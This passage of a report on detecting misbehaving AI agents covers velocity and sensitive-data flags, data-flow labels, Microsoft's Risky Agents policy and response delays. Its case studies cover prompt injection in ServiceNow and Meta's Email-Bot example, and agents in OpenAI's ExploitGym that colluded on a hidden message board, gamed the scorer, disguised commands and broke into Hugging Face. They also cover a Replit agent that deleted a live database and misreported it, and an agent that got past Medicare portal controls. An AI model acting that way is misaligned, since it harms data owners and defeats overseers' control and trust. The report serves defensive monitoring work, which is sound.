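FIDES reduces this problem by storing restricted data under a name, such as "memo 1", which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs a fact from the memo, a separate model with no tools can read it and return a limited answer, such as yes or no. A company could decide that a single yes or no about the refund policy reveals so little that the agent may send the reply to Novak. Another system, CaMeL, separates planning from data processing and tracks which values depend on which others. But Du and colleagues point out that agents often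 discover what they need during a task, so it is hard for rules of this kind to distinguish legitimate changes of plan from an attacker's influence.

FIDES also labels data by whether its source is trustworthy. An outside email is untrusted, and once the agent has read one, a rule can bar it from consequential actions such as sending messages. The list of readers alone would not prevent a hidden instruction from taking over the agent, but it would limit where the agent could send the data.

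Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking doesn't cover what people can work out from the agent's choices. If the agent calls a debt-collection service only about customers in debt, anyone who sees the call learns that the customer owes money, even if the call contains no text from the customer's record.

### When an agent summarises or infers

Scanning checks the wording of a text, and agents constantly reword text. The support agent might paraphrase the hospital note as "she has been unwell lately and would appreciate a quick refund". The sentence still reveals something about Novak's health, but it contains no identifier and none of the note's original phrases.

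*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls this loss of a restriction "semantic laundering". In its example, an agent starts with a confidential note about a critical bug in "Project Titan" authentication. The first summary changes the name to "flagship project", and the second says only "Improved login security". A detector that searches for "Titan" would miss both summaries. Information-flow tracking would keep the restriction on both, even though the second reveals almost nothing.

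*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a research agent that reads web pages and writes a memo. One page contains a planted request for a patient's cancer treatment history, and the agent rewords the request in its memo. A search for exact phrases misses it. A rule that flags any information passing from a web page into the memo catches it, but also flags harmless research, since every memo the agent writes uses information from web pages. The paper's method compares meanings instead.

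*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) combines the two approaches. The organisation registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients, and the software tracks which records the agent may have drawn on. A language model then compares the outgoing text with those records. This might let through the harmless sentence about login security and stop the one about Novak's health. But the language model can misjudge either sentence, so the method is less certain than a fixed rule.

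Labels can also get lost when data moves between systems. If the agent saves a summary in a shared document that has no field for labels, the next agent to read it will treat it as new, unlabelled data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* stresses that restrictions must remain enforceable across tasks, interfaces and agents.

Inferred facts are harder still to catch, because they may not appear in any source. If Novak regularly orders blood-glucose strips, an agent might conclude that she has diabetes and mention it to a courier. Tracking gives the conclusion the same label as the order history, so if the company labelled order histories as ordinary data that couriers may see, the message passes. Labelling every order history as health data would catch it, but a check on what the support agent reads would then treat most of its work as sensitive.

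## How are the two flags combined, and what happens when they fire?

A sensitive-data flag that fires on most of the support agent's work doesn't help a reviewer decide which alert to open first, but the amount of data involved can. An agent that opens one hospital note is probably dealing with a query, while one that opens 4,000 in an afternoon probably isn't. A company that uses both signs has to decide how much weight to give each and what the software should do when they appear.

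### Microsoft's Risky Agents policy

Microsoft sells a policy called Risky Agents that uses both flags. It belongs to the Insider Risk Management section of Purview, Microsoft's software for protecting business data. That section also monitors employees. The policy covers agents hosted on Copilot Studio and Foundry, two Microsoft services for building agents. Microsoft lists six events that can trigger the policy.

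| Trigger | Type of sign |
|---|---|
| The agent opens sensitive or priority files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service | Sensitive data |
| The agent generates a sensitive response | Sensitive data |
| The agent shares SharePoint files with people outside the organisation | Destination |
| The agent is more active than usual for the day | Velocity |
| Someone exposes the agent to a risky prompt | Possible attack |
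| The agent visits a risky website | Possible attack |

When a trigger fires in Purview, the software starts scoring the activity, and it raises an alert only if the activity exceeds the policy's thresholds. Any one of the six triggers is enough to start the scoring, so an agent that never touches sensitive data can still come under review for being unusually busy.

Microsoft's documentation still described the policy as a preview in May 2026. Microsoft's roadmap entry for the agent features, *Insider risk management for agents* (2025), had changed from "In development" to "Launched" by 13 July 2026, after several postponements. Some details may have changed since May, because Hoitingh (2026) reported in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* in December that many Purview features once marked as previews had become available or were rolling out.

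Microsoft also said in May that it applied the policy by default for all organisations. An organisation can adjust or delete the policy, according to Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025), a notice to customers. Microsoft (2026) later told customers that the released version would require a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription, so the default presumably now applies only to organisations with one of these.

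Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its service for keeping track of agents. The Risky Agents policy doesn't necessarily cover a registered agent, because the automatic version applies only to the two hosting services. Microsoft's training page *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* warns that agents don't inherit coverage from broader policies and that administrators have to add them explicitly. A company that runs its support agent on another firm's platform therefore can't assume that Purview monitors it.

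### How counts become scores

Microsoft illustrates the scoring with SharePoint events, such as downloads, in a data-leak policy for human users. The administrator sets three daily levels, and the software counts events after the trigger.

| Events in a day | Effect on the risk score | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Minimal | No alert |
| 10 to 19 | Lower | Low-severity alert |
| 20 to 29 | Medium | Medium-severity alert |
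| 30 or more | Higher | High-severity alert |

These levels might suit an office worker. If the support agent's customer records were SharePoint files, the agent would reach the top level within its first hour every day. The company would have to raise the levels considerably or use the option that compares activity with the user's usual activity.

Purview can also recommend thresholds based on the past ten days of users' activity. Most ten-day periods don't include a month-end, so thresholds chosen this way could produce a burst of alerts when the monthly reports run.

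The daily count is only one part of the score. Purview also raises the score if the user is more active than usual for that day or has a previous confirmed violation. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities* says the type and frequency of activity also matter, but doesn't give a formula. Purview uses the score to assign a low, medium or high severity, which customers can't change. It combines everything about one user into a single alert, whose severity can rise if more risky activity accumulates before anyone reviews it.

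Another measure totals a user's exfiltration activity across all channels over the past 30 days and compares it with the norm for the organisation or for similar colleagues. Microsoft's example is a salesperson who sends far more email outside the company than the average employee but no more than others on the sales team. Even this total wouldn't necessarily catch the agent that reads 46 records an hour instead of 40, because reading records inside the company isn't exfiltration.

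Purview identifies a user's peers from the organisation chart, job titles and shared access to SharePoint. An agent may have no job title or manager, so its peers are less obvious. Ten copies of the same support agent would make a natural peer group, but if one poisoned document hijacked all ten, each would still look normal beside the others.

Microsoft says that the agent policy compares an agent with its own usual activity, that agents have their own risk score and that administrators can configure the policy's thresholds. But its descriptions of the levels of 10, 20 and 30, the boost to the score, the ten-day recommendations and the 30-day comparison with peers are about human users. Some or all of these may work the same way for agents, but a customer would need to check before relying on them.

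### Either flag or both

A simpler approach is to raise an alert when either flag fires, or only when both do. As an invented example, suppose a company tests its flags on past tasks. The velocity flag fires on 2 per cent of harmless tasks and 80 per cent of harmful ones, and the sensitive-data flag fires on 10 per cent of harmless tasks and 90 per cent of harmful ones.

If the flags are independent, meaning that whether one fires has no bearing on whether the other does, the chance that both fire is the product of their separate chances:

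- Harmless tasks: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent
- Harmful tasks: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72 per cent

The chance that at least one fires is 1 minus the chance that neither does:

- Harmless tasks: 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118, or 11.8 per cent
- Harmful tasks: 1 − (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.98, or 98 per cent

In 10,000 harmless tasks, requiring both flags would cause 20 false alarms, while accepting either would cause 1,180. In 100 harmful tasks, requiring both would miss 28 and accepting either would miss two. On these figures, requiring both seems like a good trade-off for a team that can't review a thousand alerts.

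But the flags are not independent, because payroll runs, nightly backups and month-end reports involve both a lot of activity and a lot of sensitive data. Suppose that 60 per cent of the harmless tasks that set off the velocity flag also set off the sensitive-data flag. Both flags would then fire on 1.2 per cent of harmless tasks (0.02 × 0.60), giving 120 false alarms instead of 20. If every legitimate bulk job used sensitive data, there would be 200, as many as with the velocity flag alone. Requiring the second flag would then remove no false alarms, and it might still miss some harmful tasks that the velocity flag alone would catch.

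This mistake has less effect on the detection rate for harmful tasks. Requiring both flags must catch between 70 and 80 per cent of them, however much the flags overlap. The upper limit is the share that the velocity flag catches alone, and the lower limit applies if the 20 per cent of tasks that one flag misses are entirely different from the 10 per cent that the other misses. In this example, assuming independence could therefore understate the false alarms tenfold while getting the detection rate roughly right. The company can avoid the assumption by counting how often both flags fired in its records of harmless tasks.

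The flags also catch different problems, which a single detection rate doesn't show. An agent that keeps restarting a service may touch no sensitive data, and one that emails a single confidential file to a stranger does nothing unusually fast. A rule that requires both flags would always miss both cases. It makes more sense for bulk copying, where speed and sensitive data tend to occur together, but the company would still need separate rules for loops and single leaks.

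Another option is to count only sensitive items. Microsoft lets administrators restrict some policies for human users to score only activity involving priority content. The company with the support agent could likewise set a threshold of, say, five hospital notes an hour. A month-end job that reads 400 billing records would not trigger this flag, though a legitimate review of medical complaints might.

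### Untrusted content as a third sign

Neither flag records whether the agent has read something that could have hijacked it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes this into account by listing three properties an agent can have:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

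Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session, because nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the company should have another reliable way to check them.

Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot that reads its user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains hidden instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The developer could prevent this by letting the bot read messages only from trusted senders (removing A), running it where there is no private data (removing B), or requiring a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient (restricting C).

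This is a rule for designing agents, but it also suggests a flag that would fire when an agent reads outside content, then reads sensitive data, and then sends a message outside, all in the same trajectory. The order matters because a web page the agent opened after sending a message can't have caused that message. Meta similarly allows an agent to search the web and then use internal systems in the same session, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate before it switches.

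Exposure to untrusted content is easier to detect than an attack. Purview's trigger for risky prompts depends on recognising a prompt as risky, and an attacker can try to disguise it. To record exposure, the software only has to check whether the text came from outside.

But exposure is also common. The support agent reads a customer's message, opens a record and sends a reply, so nearly every query would trigger a flag based on all three properties. The company can't remove any of them without giving up the service. Allowing replies only to the customer who wrote the message isn't enough, since that customer may be the attacker and want someone else's record. The company would also have to restrict the agent to that customer's own record, which limits what a hidden instruction can obtain.

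The third sign works better for raising an alert's priority than as a requirement for triggering one. A month-end report that draws only on the company's own database involves no untrusted content, so reviewers could reasonably put its alert lower in the queue. They shouldn't dismiss the alert automatically, because a dishonest employee can misuse an agent without hidden instructions. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

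### What the software can do after a flag

A flag can lead to anything from an entry in a log to the loss of the agent's access.

| Response | Effect on the work | When it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent continues | The sign is weak but may matter later |
| Notify | The agent continues while a reviewer investigates | Any harm would be slow or easy to undo |
| Ask the user | The action waits for the user's answer | The user knows whether they wanted it |
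| Pause | The task waits for a reviewer | The action may be harmful and hard to undo |
| Block | The software refuses the action | The action breaks a clear rule |
| Disable | The agent can no longer sign in | Someone has probably taken over the agent |

The Risky Agents policy starts near the top of this table. According to Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies*, it only detects activity until an administrator turns on Adaptive Protection, which adjusts restrictions to a user's risk. Until then, a reviewer could learn that an agent had shared a confidential file, but the policy would not have prevented the sharing.

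Asking the user works well when an outsider has hijacked the agent. A user who asked for an acknowledgement to go to one supplier can easily say that no "external auditor" should receive the quote. If the user is the one stealing the data, the question has to go to someone else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. "Send this quote to an address outside the company" gives the user much more information than "Allow email?"

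Approval also has to come early enough to prevent disclosure. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply can control that message, but the agent has already read the data and may be able to disclose it some other way. Blocking one tool, such as email, has the same weakness, because an agent that can run commands and has unrestricted internet access may not need that tool to send a file.

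In Entra, an administrator can disable an agent, which prevents it from signing in to any connected application. The administrator can also confirm that the agent is compromised, which sets its risk to high and triggers any rule the company has created to block high-risk agents.

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent's work and removing its access are separate steps. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid access token, and cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Responders therefore have to do both, then check whether any data got out. OpenAI advises companies to automate only responses that have a narrow effect and were approved in advance, and to leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Cancelling one temporary permission might qualify, but disabling the payroll agent on payday because it is unusually busy probably wouldn't, given the disruption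 it could cause.

### What a delay allows

As of May 2026, Microsoft listed all of Entra's risk detections for agents as "offline", meaning that it computed them after the event. It didn't say how long this took. Suppose it takes an hour from the start of a theft until someone stops the agent, and the agent copies five records a second. It will have copied 18,000 records:

5 records × 3,600 seconds = 18,000 records

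The hour has to cover detection, review and the time until the agent's access ends. If the software needs ten minutes to raise an alert, a reviewer opens it 40 minutes later and the agent's access token lasts another ten minutes, the full hour has passed. Instant detection would save only 3,000 of the 18,000 records unless the company also made the other steps faster.

Some monitoring tools have much longer delays. Microsoft says a human user's activity takes about 48 hours to become available for Purview's activity reports, and that a new report can take another ten hours to prepare. Purview's alerts are separate from these reports, though the software may also delay alerts to avoid overwhelming reviewers. An investigation two days later can still establish what happened, but an agent that kept copying five records a second would have taken 864,000 by then.

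A delayed response matters much less when theft is slow. An agent that reads 46 records an hour will read only 46 more while a reviewer spends an hour finishing another case, so the company would gain more from a better running total than from a faster response.

### When a hard limit is better

A hard limit stops the agent without waiting for a reviewer. At five records a second, the support agent would reach a limit of 70 records an hour in 14 seconds, and the database would refuse the next read. A flag with the same threshold and a response time of one minute would let the agent read about 370 records.

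But the limit would also stop a legitimate month-end job that reads 400 records. The company could keep the flag at 70 and set the hard limit at 500, above which activity is almost never legitimate. A thief copying at full speed could then take no more than 500 records in an hour, and a reviewer would get the alert after the first 70 or so. An unusually large job would need permission in advance.

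Hard limits work best when the harm is fast or hard to reverse, legitimate work rarely crosses the limit, and software can tell exactly where the limit is. OpenAI recommends placing them as close as possible to the effect they control. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold, and network controls should stop sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations. The limit then still applies if the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone hijacks it. OpenAI says that advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends escalation, should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. The same applies to a flag that only notifies a reviewer.

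Some harmful actions stay within every numerical limit. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, and a single payment wouldn't trigger a velocity flag. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company would need a rule that requires a person to approve any new contract, whatever its price.

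## Which recent cases would the flags have caught, and which would they have missed?

Six cases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how the flags would perform outside worked examples. Four were real intrusions or thefts, one was an accident and one was a researcher's demonstration. Nobody has published a test of the two flags on any of them, so the verdicts here are mostly inferred from the volume, timing and content of the activity. They probably overstate slightly what the flags would have caught, because it is easy to choose the right thing to count after learning what happened.

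| Case | Velocity flag | Sensitive-data flag |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Yes, but it would also fire on legitimate agents | Possibly, in the victims' own systems |
| Data theft through Salesloft Drift | Probably, if it counted exported records | Only for secrets with a known format |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Probably for the group, doubtful for single agents | Perhaps, when agents shared credentials |
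| Replit database deletion | Too late, if at all | Probably not |
| ServiceNow demonstration | No | Only if it tracked who may read each ticket |
| Australian Medicare portal | Perhaps, if it counted refused requests | Probably not |

### An espionage campaign at machine speed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

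At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. (Anthropic's web summary first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.) Two requests a second is 120 a minute, twice ClawSentry's default limit of 60, so a simple velocity flag would have fired. Anthropic cites the speed as proof that software was doing the work, but an agent fixing bugs is also software, and the flag would fire on many legitimate agents too.

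Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", which suggests that the group's persistence revealed it more than its speed did. Anthropic doesn't explain what the detector measured. It could have been a running total over several days, or repeated warnings from the classifiers that Anthropic uses to recognise hacking. The detection therefore can't be credited to a velocity flag.

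The content of each request didn't help much either. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and it divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Real security testers make similar requests at similar speeds. The main difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the test, and Claude's usage log wouldn't show that.

The victims had better evidence than Anthropic, which could see only how the group used Claude. Each victim held the records of its own databases and sign-ins. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's account data, and a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. A flag comparing the number of records read with that account's usual activity could have fired during those hours. Claude also tried stolen credentials on many internal systems,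 and some of the credentials it claimed to have found didn't work, so a flag on failed sign-ins might have fired earlier. Whether any victim had such flags is not public.

### Bulk exports through a trusted chatbot

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025 thieves used stolen access tokens for that connection to export the records. Google's researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the exports ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

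The thieves used the agent's access without involving the agent itself, so Drift's log of conversations with website visitors would probably have looked normal. The evidence was in each customer's Salesforce system, which could record what the Drift connection had read.

A velocity flag suits this case better than the other cases. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) quotes Google describing systematic, large exports. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said the thieves had automated the process for each organisation. A website chatbot presumably looks up one contact at a time, so a flag based on the number of records exported would probably have fired for the first victims on 8 August.

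A flag that counted queries instead of records could have missed an export. Google's public figures also don't include how much each organisation lost, and a company that already used Drift to copy its whole contact list every night might have seen nothing unusual.

The sensitive-data flag would have worked less well. After exporting the records, the thieves searched them for secrets, such as passwords and access keys for the cloud services AWS and Snowflake. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, the stolen data included support cases as well as accounts, users and sales opportunities. Support cases contain free text, and a customer may well paste a password into one. A pattern detector could recognise an AWS key but probably not a password in the middle of a sentence, and labelling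 every support case as sensitive would trigger an alert whenever Drift opened one.

The timing also shows how activity can be split between organisations. According to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June, when they stole the tokens. Customers had no exports to count until August, and then each could see only its own data leaving through a connection it had approved. Salesforce could see one application exporting from hundreds of customers in 11 days, so counting exports by application across all customers would have given a much stronger sign than any single customer's count.

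Customers who relied on others for a warning had to wait. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August and urged customers to reconnect Drift, but did not mention the stolen tokens. Google warned of the data theft on 26 August, 18 days after the exports began. Çelebi (2025) reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace. This cut off the thieves but presumably also interrupted service for every company using the app properly. A customer with its own flag could have disconnected one application on the first day.

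### Hundreds of agents, a few messages each

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some of them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages. They then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

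OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

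The agents posted an average of about 58 messages and files each. An agent active for two days would have posted little more than one an hour, too few for any sensible per-agent threshold to catch. But together the agents posted more than 500 an hour. A threshold on the group's total would probably have raised a flag, especially if it counted writes to the package service. The agents needed that service only to download software, so the normal number of writes was presumably close to zero.

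Average activity across agents can hide one that is unusually busy. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others and made about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A per-agent limit might have stopped it, but the agents it directed also delegated work among themselves, so the rest of the group could probably have carried on without it.

A running total of tokens per task might have helped identify the agents that joined the message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join as their tasks got harder and they spent more tokens on reasoning. The test had 898 tasks, and the 198 that no model had ever solved accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. However, OpenAI had given some agents very large token budgets to find the limits of their abilities. A threshold low enough to be useful would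 also have flagged agents that were honestly struggling with a hard problem.

OpenAI did get warnings, and some came before the attack:

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
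| 5 July | An alert followed heavy agent activity that had made the package service unavailable | Staff found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual calls to an identity system | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The alert of 27 June largely worked as a flag should. It fired two weeks before the break-in and led staff to the message board, but they judged that the test could continue. An agent in a hacking test is expected to act like a hacker, so a warning about hacking is easy to explain away.

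On 5 July the volume of activity helped reveal a problem only because it had disabled a service. OpenAI doesn't describe the alert as a velocity flag. A group threshold set well below the service's capacity would probably have fired sooner, since activity had been heavy for days.

A sensitive-data flag might have fired on the morning of 10 July, when an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. A scan for secrets on the package service could have found the credentials about 19 hours before the agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, but someone would have had to think of scanning there. Later transfers would have been harder to recognise because the agents encrypted some of the stolen data, and OpenAI had no reason to have labelled data that belonged to Hugging Face.

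Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and being fairly cautious about it. Caution may keep counts low, but the intrusion was still fast. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access on several groups of servers. A reviewer who checked alerts once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

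### One deletion

Velocity flags are also poor at stopping a harmful action that happens only once. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

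A flag that counts commands might have counted only one. The agent later admitted to running several unauthorised commands, but its account isn't reliable. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then did. AI Incident Database's *Replit* adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results. An independent log would have been a much more useful record of what the agent had done than its apology.

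A count of deleted records would have exceeded 2,000, enough to trigger a flag at almost any threshold, but the software would have had that count only after the deletion. The agent said the loss took seconds, so even a reviewer who opened the alert immediately would have been too late to prevent it.

A sensitive-data flag would have caught the deletion only with an unusual setup. Most of these flags check the data an agent reads or sends, and deleting data involves neither. A check on the tool call could have matched the name of the live database, but an agent that builds software around a database may use it all day, so the same check could also flag routine work. To single out this call, the check would need to test whether it deleted data and whether a freeze was in force. If it could do that, blocking the call would make more sense than flagging it.

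Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also chose prevention. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". Fortune reports that the company also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin's data was saved because it could be recovered. If a deletion is irreversible, the owner can only learn from a flag what was lost.

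### One ticket copied into another

A flag that counts actions can miss a small leak, just as it can miss a single deletion. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software-security firm AppOmni, demonstrated such a leak in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage support tickets, and nobody lost real data.

AppOmni describes how Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read other people's. He then wrote a ticket containing a hidden instruction. When an administrator's agent read it, the agent recruited a more powerful agent, which copied the text of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

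The theft took about one read and one update. An agent that sorts tickets may do both hundreds of times a day, so no velocity threshold would separate this pair from the rest. An attacker could repeat the theft on another ticket the next day and barely change the count.

The usual sensitive-data checks would also work poorly here. The agents had the administrator's access rights, so they were allowed to read the restricted ticket. A check on outgoing data would have nothing to inspect because the text stayed inside ServiceNow. Costello also found that agents could email stolen information where the system allowed it, and a check on outgoing data might catch the email if it recognised the contents.

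Labels that list the permitted readers would work better. Costello's low-privileged user could read the second ticket but not the first, so copying text from the first to the second would break the label's rule. ServiceNow's access rules already contained the information needed for this check. They had blocked the same user's direct request but allowed an administrator's agent to copy the text across.

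Costello recommends comparing an agent's original task with the tools it uses. An agent asked to categorise one ticket has no obvious reason to open another and rewrite the first one's description. AppOmni has an interest in recommending this method because it sells a product that looks for such departures, but the method fits this case better than a count would. The comparison would be less clear-cut for an agent with a broad task, such as resolving the ticket, because that could involve looking up earlier tickets.

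AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that ServiceNow considered the behaviour "as designed". The company updated its documentation and warned customers, but left communication between agents on by default. To prevent the leak, customers have to change their settings, for example by making a person approve each update. If they don't, their logs will show an administrator's agents reading and updating tickets, as those agents normally do.

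### Refused requests at a government portal

An agent can also take data that nobody in its organisation knows is restricted. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the portal held aggregated statistics and they did not believe the agent had accessed personal medical information.

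A detector that looks for names or patient numbers would find neither in a table of national totals. Classifying data by location could have made matters worse on OpenAI's side, because a rule that treats everything from the open web as public, as FIDES does, might have labelled files reached through a public website as public. Services Australia, which runs the portal, was in a much better position to know which files were internal.

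A count of refused requests looks more promising. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, the Ukrainian news site bzh.life's account of a Reuters report, quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent kept looking for another way in. Both organisations should have logged the refusals, OpenAI as failed tool calls and the portal's operator probably as rejected requests.

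The number of refusals isn't public, however. Three or four would look like the broken links and login pages that any research agent encounters. An agent that visits hundreds of websites might collect dozens of refusals without trying to get around any of them. It would be more suspicious if the same site refused an agent several times and then let it download files from the restricted area. A flag for that sequence only works if the log records which site refused each request and what the agent tried next, but it doesn't need to recognise sensitive data.

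OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, while it was investigating misaligned behaviour by its models. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

### Logs that nobody reads, and logs that someone changes

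OpenAI evidently had enough information to identify the Medicare intrusion, but took 54 days to do so. The other two cases with firm dates also had long delays.

| Case | Harmful activity began | First known warning from the company responsible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | Public notice, 20 August | 12 days |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
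| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's discovery, 11 August | 54 days |

The gaps aren't strictly comparable, because Salesloft may have known of the problem before its public notice. Hugging Face found the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's alert three days later came from separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI has not reported any alert triggered by the attack on Hugging Face.

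A faster flag would shorten these gaps only if someone acted on it, and OpenAI has changed its procedure as well as its detectors. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. When an alert pages the teams, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would be expected to pause if they were still unsure, but every false alarm they couldn't resolve in time would interrupt legitimate work.

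OpenAI has added detectors for unusual traffic volumes and exfiltration. It also claims that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The company made this judgement itself, after it knew what to look for.

Even a careful reviewer depends on an accurate log. ThaiCERT reports that the Drift thieves deleted records of their queries to reduce the chance of detection. A flag that counted data records as they left Salesforce would still have worked, but one that checked the list of queries the next morning might have missed the theft.

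Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to disguise their activity. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had made one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. A company can avoid relying on the agent's version by taking its counts from database or network logs that the agent has no permission to change.

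## How well do activity limits and data-flow rules perform in controlled tests?

The recent cases can only suggest what the flags might have caught. In a controlled test, researchers can give an agent the same task with and without a defence and compare the results. The closest thing to a test of velocity flags is Du and colleagues' test of RATION, their framework for limiting what an agent does during a task, though RATION uses totals per task rather than rates. It also has no sensitive-data flag, so the evidence on sensitive data comes mostly from defences that restrict where data can go.

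### How RATION sets its limits

RATION uses records of past harmless tasks, which a language model sorts into categories such as purchases or refunds. For each category, RATION sets separate thresholds for total tool calls, tokens, and calls that change data or contact an outside party. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, which about one run in 20 exceeded.

When a call exceeds a threshold, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. The agent can drop the call or propose it again, and the threshold then rises by half. For example, if the threshold is 20 calls, RATION would hold the 21st and raise the threshold to 30. These thresholds are closer to reminders than to hard limits, because an agent that proposed every held call again could make 100 calls after only four holds.

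RATION blocks a call outright if it breaks one of the user's constraints, which a language model extracts from the request beforehand. It also blocks any tool that agents didn't use in past tasks of the same category.

### Attack success and utility

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with attacks attached. DTap covers 14 kinds of work, from customer service to medicine. AgentDyn consists of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to plan as it goes, and AgentDojo and ASB are older and better established. All the attacks in the main test used prompt injection. There were three measures:

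- **Attack success:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's request.
- **Benign utility:** the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.

An attacked run can count towards both of the first two measures. For example, an agent might acknowledge a request for a quote, as the user asked, and also email the quote to the attacker.

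| Benchmark | Attack success, without → with RATION | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
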